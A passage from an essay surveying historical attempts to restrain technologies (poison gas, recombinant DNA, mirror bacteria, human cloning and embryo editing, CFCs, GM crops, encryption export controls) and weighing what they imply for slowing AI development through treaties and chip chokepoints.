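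The promise about gas had no time limit, but it lapsed if a country that had not signed joined the war, and the United States had refused to sign. It also covered only gas fired in shells. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas towards the French lines. German officials argued that this did not break the promise because no shells had been used. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and by the usual estimate gas killed about 90,000 people during the war.

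Better wording in the ban would probably have delayed the use of gas by a few months at most. Germany's dye industry already made chlorine in bulk, so the army didn't need to build up a forbidden stockpile that others might have noticed. The war had reached a deadlock, each side hoped gas would break it, and no one could punish a violator who was already an enemy. After the first attack, a government that kept its word would have gained nothing and faced gas without any of its own.

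The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again banned only the use of gas in war, and many governments that joined kept large stocks and reserved the right to retaliate in kind. As Summerscales notes, the major powers largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the treaty did. Italy had already used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not respond with gas.

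## When has a profitable or scientifically valuable technology been held back?

An army can do without poison gas if its enemy has none either, but a software firm has customers who will pay for each improvement. Kurzweil thought this economic imperative made commercial technology impossible to stop. Grace doubts this, and lists valuable technologies that she guesses people have drastically slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Such delays are evidently common, but they vary widely in how long they last, what they cost, and whether anyone was making money from the technology at the time.

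### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial genes and put the result into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

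Joining DNA soon became much easier. Researchers found an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will fit together. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used it to combine two rings of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

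In July 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Nearly everything else in molecular biology could continue. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium.

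In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next. James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner promoted a different safeguard: using bacteria and viruses too disabled to survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had a design on paper by morning. The next evening, lawyers explained what a court might do to a scientist whose experiment hurt somebody, and Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. On the last day they voted to resume work, with stricter safeguards for experiments expected to be more dangerous, and to leave some experiments undone. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

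The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and issued full guidelines in 1976. It enforces them through its funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that accepts NIH support for such research must apply the guidelines to all its projects of this kind, including those funded by others.

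*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that the work of two graduate students in Berg's laboratory aroused both fear and excitement. The moratorium lasted about seven months, but Fredrickson writes that nobody substantially relaxed the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978. By then money was at stake. Boyer had co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several teams had raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to fly to a military laboratory in England to find a room secure enough for experiments with the human gene. Researchers in San Francisco used a ring of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and then had to destroy the result. Genentech assembled its gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and won the race in 1978.

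Commercial pressure loosened the rules, and somebody broke them at least once, but they lasted. They probably did patients little harm, because people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. The danger also looks smaller in hindsight, since by 1977 specialists had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Berg may have had mixed feelings. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) begins with him reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

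The guidelines are still in force half a century later, but NIH may soon replace them. It published a draft replacement policy in August 2026, and its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* invites comments until 19 October.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody can build yet, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create any without strong evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the 38, including Adamala, had previously worked towards a mirror cell.

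The signatories' request is a good example of fine-grained relinquishment. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down, and the signatories want that research to continue. They still have to decide how early to stop. If scientists gave up only the final step, almost no useful research would be lost, but somebody could then take that step quickly. Giving up earlier steps would widen the margin of safety but sacrifice more research. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist in Texas, thinks the danger is too distant to justify restrictions now, and has compared them to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later.

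Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and some funders have said they will not support creating mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. Governments have mostly sought advice, so restraint still depends more on researchers and funders than on law. Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells mirror bacteria and even supporters of the research thought such bacteria were at least ten years away. The case is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants to act early, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if a mirror organism became both easy to make and profitable.

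### Cloned children

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, there is no credible report of a cloned child. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have cloned one but never produced evidence.

Governments tried and failed to write a treaty against human cloning. According to the American broadcaster VOA, every country at the United Nations wanted to ban the cloning of babies. They disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which the United States and many Catholic countries also wanted to ban. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reports that the resulting non-binding declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Several countries immediately said they would ignore it, though they continued to ban reproductive cloning under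 their own laws.

Another explanation for the absence of cloned children is that cloning works badly. The 2024 paper *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* reports live-birth rates of 1% to 3% for most mammals and frequent developmental abnormalities in cloned animals. At 2%, a clinic would need about fifty cloned embryos for one live birth. Breeders accept such losses with cattle, but few parents would, and most people who want a child have easier ways to have one. The absence of human cloning is therefore weak evidence that societies can resist a profitable technology.

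### Edited children

Editing an embryo's genes could have more customers. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China later amended its criminal code to forbid implanting edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

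He Jiankui's experiment shows that one determined person can break a norm, but nobody is known to have followed him, and other scientists condemned him almost at once. The condemnation was less absolute than it sounded. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a summit held the same week, who thought the risks too great for clinical trials but said it was time to define a responsible path towards them.

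About 30 European countries have accepted a binding convention against heritable genome editing in humans, but no worldwide treaty exists, so restrictions depend mainly on national laws. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* summarises a survey of 106 countries, published in 2020 and co-written by two of the group's staff. The survey found that 75 countries prohibited the practice, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. In the other 31, a clinic might find no clear rule against it.

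The American ban is fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the ban consists of roughly a hundred words that Congress has attached to its annual spending bills for about a decade. They forbid the drug regulator even to consider a trial with edited embryos. If Congress left them out one year, companies could apply to run such trials.

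Several companies have sought to edit human embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin Genomics in New York is testing its editing tools on cells from donated embryos and hopes to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says it would be unethical not to pursue a safe technology that could help hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was considering work abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have closed. A *WIRED* article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society blames money problems and internal conflict.

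Tie's figure greatly overstates the number of people who need embryo editing. Most couples at risk can already use IVF to create several embryos, test them, and implant one without the disease. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child of their own if every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that found fewer than a dozen births a year to such couples in the United States. There may be thousands of these couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is much more common. Editing could also help a larger group of couples who can produce healthy embryos through IVF, but only a few. Nicole Ezra, whom NPR interviewed, carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer. After several rounds of IVF, she and her husband had one healthy embryo, which they lost to a miscarriage.

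Parents who want cleverer or taller children would be a far bigger market. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that enhancement was the only real use for the technology. Nobody knows how to reliably enhance a trait like intelligence, which depends on a great many genes. Even correcting one gene is difficult, because the edit may take effect in only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. A team at Columbia University has reported progress with newer tools, but Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* notes that the team calls clinical use premature.

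So the ban has placed a heavy burden on a small number of families, and it has not yet faced strong commercial pressure. I expect the real test to come if editing becomes safe, especially if it begins to work for enhancement. Meanwhile, some countries are strengthening their laws. Jiji Press, in *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, reports that on 17 July 2026 Japan's parliament made implanting an edited embryo punishable by up to ten years in prison. Japan already prohibited it, but without penalties. The Ukrainian site UA.News adds that the law takes effect in July 2027 and still allows basic research under a minister's supervision.

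### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Unlike cloning, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already a large business when governments decided to eliminate them. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and hard to burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring.

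The market did not produce a substitute for CFCs by itself. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had largely stopped looking for one around 1980, because the alternatives would cost more and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a demand. DuPont also stood to profit from a ban, since it was better placed than most of its competitors to make the replacements.

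In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the science became clearer and substitutes appeared, they tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for new equipment. Production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010.

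Every country eventually joined the treaty, whereas Kurzweil's argument suggests that some country would have stayed out and taken over the CFC business. The negotiators had anticipated holdouts, so the treaty barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. The treaty also took effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so a non-member could sell to at most a third of the old market, and to less as more countries joined.

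Some manufacturers still broke the ban. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, and another team traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Breaking the ban was evidently still profitable, but violations could be detected because anyone with a good enough instrument could measure the gas in the air.

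When the phase-out reached asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, American patients had to switch from cheap CFC inhalers to patented replacements, and the average amount insured patients paid for a common drug rose from about $14 to $25 per prescription. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs also warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. The Montreal Protocol is very good evidence that governments can remove a profitable product from the world market, but in this case substitutes let people keep refrigerators and the other things CFCs had been used for.

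### Genetically modified crops

European governments held back genetically modified (GM) crops for much longer than American biologists held back their experiments. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops, largely because several member states refused to cooperate. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then approvals had resumed, but mostly for imports. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory without proving that a crop is harmful, and more than half soon did so. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, is grown commercially in the EU, mainly in Spain.

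Europe's restrictions did not stop GM crops elsewhere. Farmers in other parts of the world plant them on around 200 million hectares, and European farmers feed their animals imported GM soya. The restrictions therefore fell mainly on European growers and seed companies. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. The growers' loss is hard to measure. In a 2014 review of 147 studies, Klümper and Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, but the gains were larger in developing countries, where pests are a bigger problem.

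The early GM crops saved farmers money but tasted the same, so European consumers could barely notice what they were missing. This may help explain why the restriction lasted. The EU has become more open to plants with small genetic edits that ordinary breeding could have produced. In December 2025, negotiators for its parliament and governments agreed to exempt many of these plants from the GM rules.

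In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues reported that they had added genes to rice that make its grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The crop, called Golden Rice, was meant to help people whose diets lack the vitamin. The World Health Organization has estimated that this deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months. By 2005 Kurzweil was already blaming activists for delaying Golden Rice. No country approved commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021.

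Researchers disagree about how many of those 21 years to blame on opponents. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to the delay over the previous decade. They assumed that farmers could have started planting around 2002. That seems too early, because the first version of the rice contained little beta-carotene and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Stone and Glover argued that breeding was the main obstacle. In field trials, an early favourite yielded less than ordinary rice, and researchers had to switch to another line. Regulation made such setbacks more expensive, since each new line needs its own safety file. Protesters also tore up a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013.

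By 2008, Filipino officials had greatly reduced vitamin deficiency among young children, partly by handing out capsules, so the rice would have helped less there than in 2000. Even so, if earlier approval would have saved only 1% of the 125,000 or more children a year who were dying from the deficiency worldwide, each year of delay led to more than a thousand deaths.

In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit for Golden Rice and ordered a halt to commercial planting, because it did not think the government had shown the crop was safe. Food regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia had already found the rice safe to eat. Kurzweil was right that such delays can do serious harm, but he was less justified in treating them as a minor obstacle to technology, because opponents have kept a finished, donated product from most of the people it was designed for.

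### Encryption

American officials had much less success when they tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required companies to get a licence to export it, so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages.

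Software companies therefore often made two versions of a product. Netscape's web browser used keys of 128 binary digits for Americans and effectively 40 for foreigners. A 40-digit key has

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

possible values, and in January 1997 a graduate student named Ian Goldberg used about 250 university computers to find one in three and a half hours. Each extra digit doubles the work, so the same computers would need $2^{88}$ times as long for a 128-digit key, or about $10^{23}$ years. Yet the stronger version cost practically nothing more to make.

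In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Somebody put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years, though even a conviction could not have recalled those copies, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

The controls also had a legal weakness. Officials told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he needed no licence to export a textbook containing encryption programs, but then refused to let him export the same programs on a floppy disk. Zimmermann's supporters used this distinction to export PGP by printing its source code as a set of books. Volunteers in Europe bought the books, scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program, all legally. In a separate case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein,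 federal judges held that source code was speech protected by the American constitution.

Publishing the code defeated the controls because it gave away everything a user needed. A person with the recipe for a bomb still has to find uranium, but anyone with the source code of PGP and an ordinary computer could make a working copy in minutes and pass on a thousand more. The secret could not be kept at a few sites either, since mathematicians outside the United States understood the methods perfectly well. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. (A published AI model can spread in the same way, but running a large one takes much more hardware.)

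American companies complained that they were losing sales to these foreign competitors, and in January 2000 the government let them export most strong encryption after a single review. It also lifted most export restrictions on published source code. Some rules remain in 2026, especially for sanctioned countries, but strong encryption is now standard in phones and browsers almost everywhere.

The export controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, but mainly among the users officials had least reason to fear. Criminals and foreign governments that cared about secrecy could get PGP, while for years most people abroad used the weak encryption that came with their browser. Many websites never removed the weak version after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using the old export-grade keys, and the vulnerable sites included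 some belonging to the American government.

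## What made restraint succeed or fail?

Governments took CFCs off the world market but could not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, though companies made money from both. Scientists could detect banned CFCs in the air, whereas copying an encryption program left no such trace. Refrigerators also ran well enough on other gases, while weaker encryption did not keep messages secret. The table compares the main cases on visibility, substitutes and three other conditions. Its entries are rough judgements, and "held" means that most of those who could have gone ahead with the technology did not.

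| Case | Capable actors | Would a breach show? | Substitute | Profit along the way | Public aversion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | One state, another close behind | Only with intrusive inspections | None | Little | Strong | Failed |
| Spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 | Several dozen states | Usually, but sometimes late | An ally's protection, for many | Some, from civil nuclear power | Strong | Mostly held |
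| Biological weapons since 1972 | Many states | Rarely | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Little from weapons, much from the same science | Strong | Mixed |
| Blinding lasers | Several states | In use, but not in storage | Ordinary weapons | Little | Fairly strong | Held |
| Gas and bombing, 1899 | The great powers | Yes, at once | None that broke the deadlock | Little | Some | Failed |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | One government without rivals | Mostly | Swords and bows, in part | Little | Weak | Mixed |
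| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Probably, on publication | Other experiments, then disabled bacteria | None at first | Some | Held, then eased |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Unclear | Mirror molecules | None yet | Mostly among scientists | Too early to say |
| Cloned children | Unclear | Perhaps | Other ways to have a child | Little | Very strong | Held |
| Edited children | Many laboratories | Perhaps | IVF with testing, for most | Little so far | Strong | Held, one known breach |
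| CFCs | Dozens of manufacturers | Yes, in the air | Other gases, after regulation | Large | Fairly strong | Held |
| GM crops in the EU | Many companies and farmers | Yes, by testing | Ordinary crops | Moderate | Strong | Held in Europe only |
| Encryption exports | Anyone with a computer | Rarely | None as secure | Large | Weak | Failed |
| AI | A few leaders, many followers | Training yes, copying no | For some uses | Large | Weaker than for weapons | Undecided |

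The availability of substitutes best fits the pattern of success and failure. Wherever restraint held, most people could get much of what they wanted in another way. Barnett and colleagues use this to dismiss the example of nuclear power, since countries that turned against it still had coal and gas. But restraint can also produce substitutes, as it did with the replacements for CFCs. Drago similarly argues that solar and wind power became competitive because people worried about the climate and paid for development early. A government that waits for a substitute before acting may therefore wait a long time.

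The number of actors is a poor predictor of whether restraint succeeds. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors have access to a technology, and when one actor's defection gives the others a reason to defect. Encryption fits the first part of this warning. Yet two governments failed to agree on control of the bomb in 1946, while dozens of laboratories kept the moratorium of 1974. A biologist who broke the moratorium might have gained a publication without endangering the laboratories that waited, whereas a state that gave up the bomb while its rival built one would have been at the rival's mercy.

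Seeing a breach helps only if somebody can respond to it. Germany's use of gas at Ypres was plain to see, but nobody could punish Germany for it. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could refuse to trade with countries that stayed out. That treaty also succeeded even though the chemicals it restricted were profitable. It helped that the largest manufacturer expected to sell the replacements.

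AI combines features of the successes and the failures. Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, contrasts missile silos, which are large and distinctive, with a fermenter that could be making beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster of AI chips is as conspicuous as the silos, but like the fermenter it has many permitted uses, so an observer who finds the building still doesn't know what the chips are computing.

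### Twelve cases and five conditions

The table has twelve cases with an outcome, not counting mirror bacteria and AI. Even if each of the five conditions were simply present or absent, they could combine in $2^5 = 32$ ways. At least twenty of those combinations therefore have no example among the twelve cases, and AI's combination may well be one of them.

Coincidence is also a problem. Having a substitute goes with restraint holding, and lacking one with restraint failing, in ten of the twelve cases, if the two mixed outcomes count as misses. Suppose that none of the five conditions really mattered and that each matched the outcome by the toss of a coin. The chance that a particular condition would match at least ten times is

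$$\frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} \approx 1.9\%,$$

and the chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 9%. That looks fairly reassuring. But somebody could reasonably say that ordinary shells were a substitute for gas, or that an ally's promise is no substitute for a bomb of one's own. Those two changes reduce the matches to eight, and the chance that at least one useless condition would do as well rises to 66%. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to settle doubtful entries in favour of a theory.

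The cases are also not independent. Nixon could give up biological weapons partly because he had nuclear ones, and the superpowers that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty also shaped most other arms agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen international nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of post-war arms control. Those two cover chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe, and the European treaty has since collapsed.

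So the cases are more useful for learning how restraint works than for estimating how likely it is to work. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, defends such comparisons on these grounds. If a policy worked for uranium but would not work for AI, the reason for the difference is worth knowing.

### Electric taxis and atomic aircraft

The larger problem is deciding which cases belong in the table. Weapons that nobody built get little attention, as Maas points out, and many abandoned projects probably left no record. In Verfassungsblog, he adds that even a recorded case is easy to misread. If a government dropped a project because of its risks, historians may later assume that the project could never have worked, and that the government would have raced to finish it if it could have. Missing and misread cases both make restraint look rarer than it was.

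The opposite mistake is to count failed projects as restraint. Maas's examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which he says were abandoned because of cost and worries about risk. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars trying to build one. The aircraft had to carry a reactor and enough shielding to protect the crew, and a useful version was still a long way off when President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. The danger was real, but it takes little restraint for a government to give up a bomber it can't get to work.

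There is a sharper dispute over early electric cars. Maas writes that they had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A reader of his essay found this deeply implausible and blamed the batteries. The energy figures support the reader's explanation. A lead battery of the time stored roughly 20 watt-hours per kilogram. Petrol holds about 12,000, so even an engine that wasted nine tenths of it got about 60 times as much useful energy per kilogram as the battery stored. But taste and technology are hard to separate here. Electric cars were seen as cars for women partly because they needed no hand crank and suited short trips in town.

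Morrison (2025) cites London's electric taxis of 1897 as proof that people can give up a technology already in use. The taxis' operators avoided slow charging by swapping batteries in minutes at a central station. The taxis still disappeared within about two years, largely because they were unreliable and expensive to run.

A case should count as restraint only if the technology was feasible, somebody wanted it, and those who could have had it refused for reasons other than cost. Early electric cars fail this test under both Maas's account, in which buyers preferred something else, and his critic's, in which the cars were not good enough. Neither account describes anyone who wanted an electric car and could get one but decided against it because of the harm it might do.

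Several rows of the table look weaker under the same test. Blinding lasers were feasible, but armies only mildly wanted them, and human cloning may not have been feasible enough to tempt anyone. Recombinant DNA passes easily, since the experiments were feasible and the scientists who postponed them badly wanted the results. CFCs also pass. Cost is the hardest part of the test to apply, because a refusal can be what makes a technology expensive. For example, a company may cancel a power station because regulators, responding to danger, demanded so many safety features that it would lose money.

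*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, similarly defines its cases as technologies that somebody had a large incentive to pursue but rejected because of harms that would not soon fall on the people deciding. It lists about a dozen plausible cases that it has not investigated and only three that it has: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It estimates that, for COVID-19 alone, the absence of such trials led to between 100,000 and a million deaths and cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. It attributes their absence to the incentives of ethics committees. People blame a committee if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented.

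### Maas's list and what AI lacks

The broadest collection is Maas's list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, which he described in comments on an online forum. He warned that many cases needed much more analysis and that he had rated subjectively how strong the restraint was and how far it carries over to advanced AI. He planned to develop the list into a paper, but no full analysis seems to have appeared. His caution was justified, because one of his published examples, the Tokugawa ban on guns, never happened.

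If only a quarter of the 160 cases would pass the test and no other cases exist, the true number is 40. If all of them would pass and an equal number left no record, it is 320. Even an exact count would not give a success rate, because that also requires knowing how many attempts to hold a technology back failed. A list of successes is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely its next attempt is to work.

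Maas does not claim that the list makes restraint of AI likely. He names three features that seem to have helped when one country or institution held back on its own: a long and uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. The atomic aircraft had the first two. No airline was buying early versions, so the work ended when the American government stopped funding it.

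AI research was once closer to this position. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a ten-year programme to build machines that think. According to Maas, it dropped the programme in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. One agency could make a large difference then because few customers would pay for the results. In 2026 several companies sell each new generation of models while they build the next. Maas judged in 2022 that public aversion was also absent or weaker for AI than in the earlier cases. Of his three features, aversion could change fastest, since a single accident can turn the public against a technology.

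The stage of development also matters. The Effective Altruism Forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than spread, because once a technology exists, other countries can copy a proven design. Encryption fits this pattern. CFCs are an exception because they were curbed after they had spread everywhere, but factories needed a steady supply of the gas, whereas a copied program keeps working without one. The same is true of a copied AI model, which is one reason Peter Barnett classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks a government's refusal to accept inspections could be reversed.

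### A technology worth ten times the economy

Perhaps none of these cases is relevant to AI, because none of the technologies was valuable enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) suggest in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that AI able to replace human workers in most jobs could plausibly make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. Governments would then have an enormous incentive to allow it, and companies to evade any rule against it. They write that the historical record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold is "sparse", because hardly any such technologies have existed.

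The gap in scale is real. The most valuable continuing case AI Impacts has investigated is geoengineering, or cooling the planet by methods such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a tenfold increase would add at least $900 trillion a year, 90 to 900 times the geoengineering estimate. Nobody has tried geoengineering on a large scale, so its value is uncertain too.

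Erdil and Besiroglu cite the Industrial Revolution as the closest precedent. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and had a mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Parliament repealed the bans once they were plainly futile.

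This is good evidence that a country can't keep a very profitable technology to itself for long. It is much weaker evidence about restraint, because Britain wasn't giving anything up. British mills were getting rich from the same machines, which showed foreign competitors how valuable the machines were. Nobody knows what would have happened if Britain and its rivals had all feared the machines and agreed not to build them.

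Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could delay AI's economic effects, but consider it unlikely to block explosive growth altogether. A five-year delay would still be consistent with their conclusion, and it might be enough for someone who needs five years to make AI safe.

High stakes can also strengthen the motive for caution. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheats also expose military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI and concludes that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail. But it predicts that states would accept more exposure for a treaty limited to superintelligence, because the stakes would be much higher.

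A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Let $p$ be the chance that a race to build the technology ends in disaster, $L$ the loss if it does, and $G$ the gain if it does not. Before the cost of inspections, giving up the race is worth

$$pL - (1-p)G.$$

Take $G = 10$ and $L = 100$. If a government puts the chance of disaster at 20%, giving up the race is worth 12. If inspections cost it 20 in exposed secrets, it will refuse the treaty. Now multiply the gain and the loss by ten and leave the cost of inspections alone. The treaty is worth 120, and the government should sign. But a government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% starts at −4.5, and the higher stakes take it to −45, so it has ten times as much reason to race. (The calculation leaves out cheating, which would make both governments warier of a treaty.)

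Unprecedented value makes governments that doubt the danger more eager to race and those that accept the danger more eager to stop, so it does not by itself determine whether restraint succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that large, visible failures of AI might scare people into action. A treaty followed the discovery of the ozone hole within about two years, but the Baruch Plan failed after Hiroshima, even though nobody doubted what the bomb could do.

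## Is AI development spread too widely to be controlled?

Governments frightened enough to want a halt would still need something they could control. Kurzweil expected them to fail because a field with many separate projects has no centre to shut down. AI in 2026 partly fits his description, since several companies can build a leading model and others match it within months. But almost all of them depend on the same few chip suppliers. Advanced chips are therefore a chokepoint, an input that many projects need and few suppliers make.

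### A lead of seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 held first place on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to a 2026 Epoch data insight. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none kept it for 100 days.

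These changes in the lead make the field look somewhat more crowded than it is. Some were between two models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook its o1-mini in December 2024. Epoch also counts every increase in the score, even some too small to be statistically significant. All the leading models were American. In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

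Still, if any one company had stopped work, a rival would probably have surpassed its last model within a few months. A joint halt by all the leading American companies would slow development more, but how much more would depend on the companies behind them, many of which are Chinese and publish their models' parameters.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far these open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, they found the last date on which no leading model was clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to outscore the closed one, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance.

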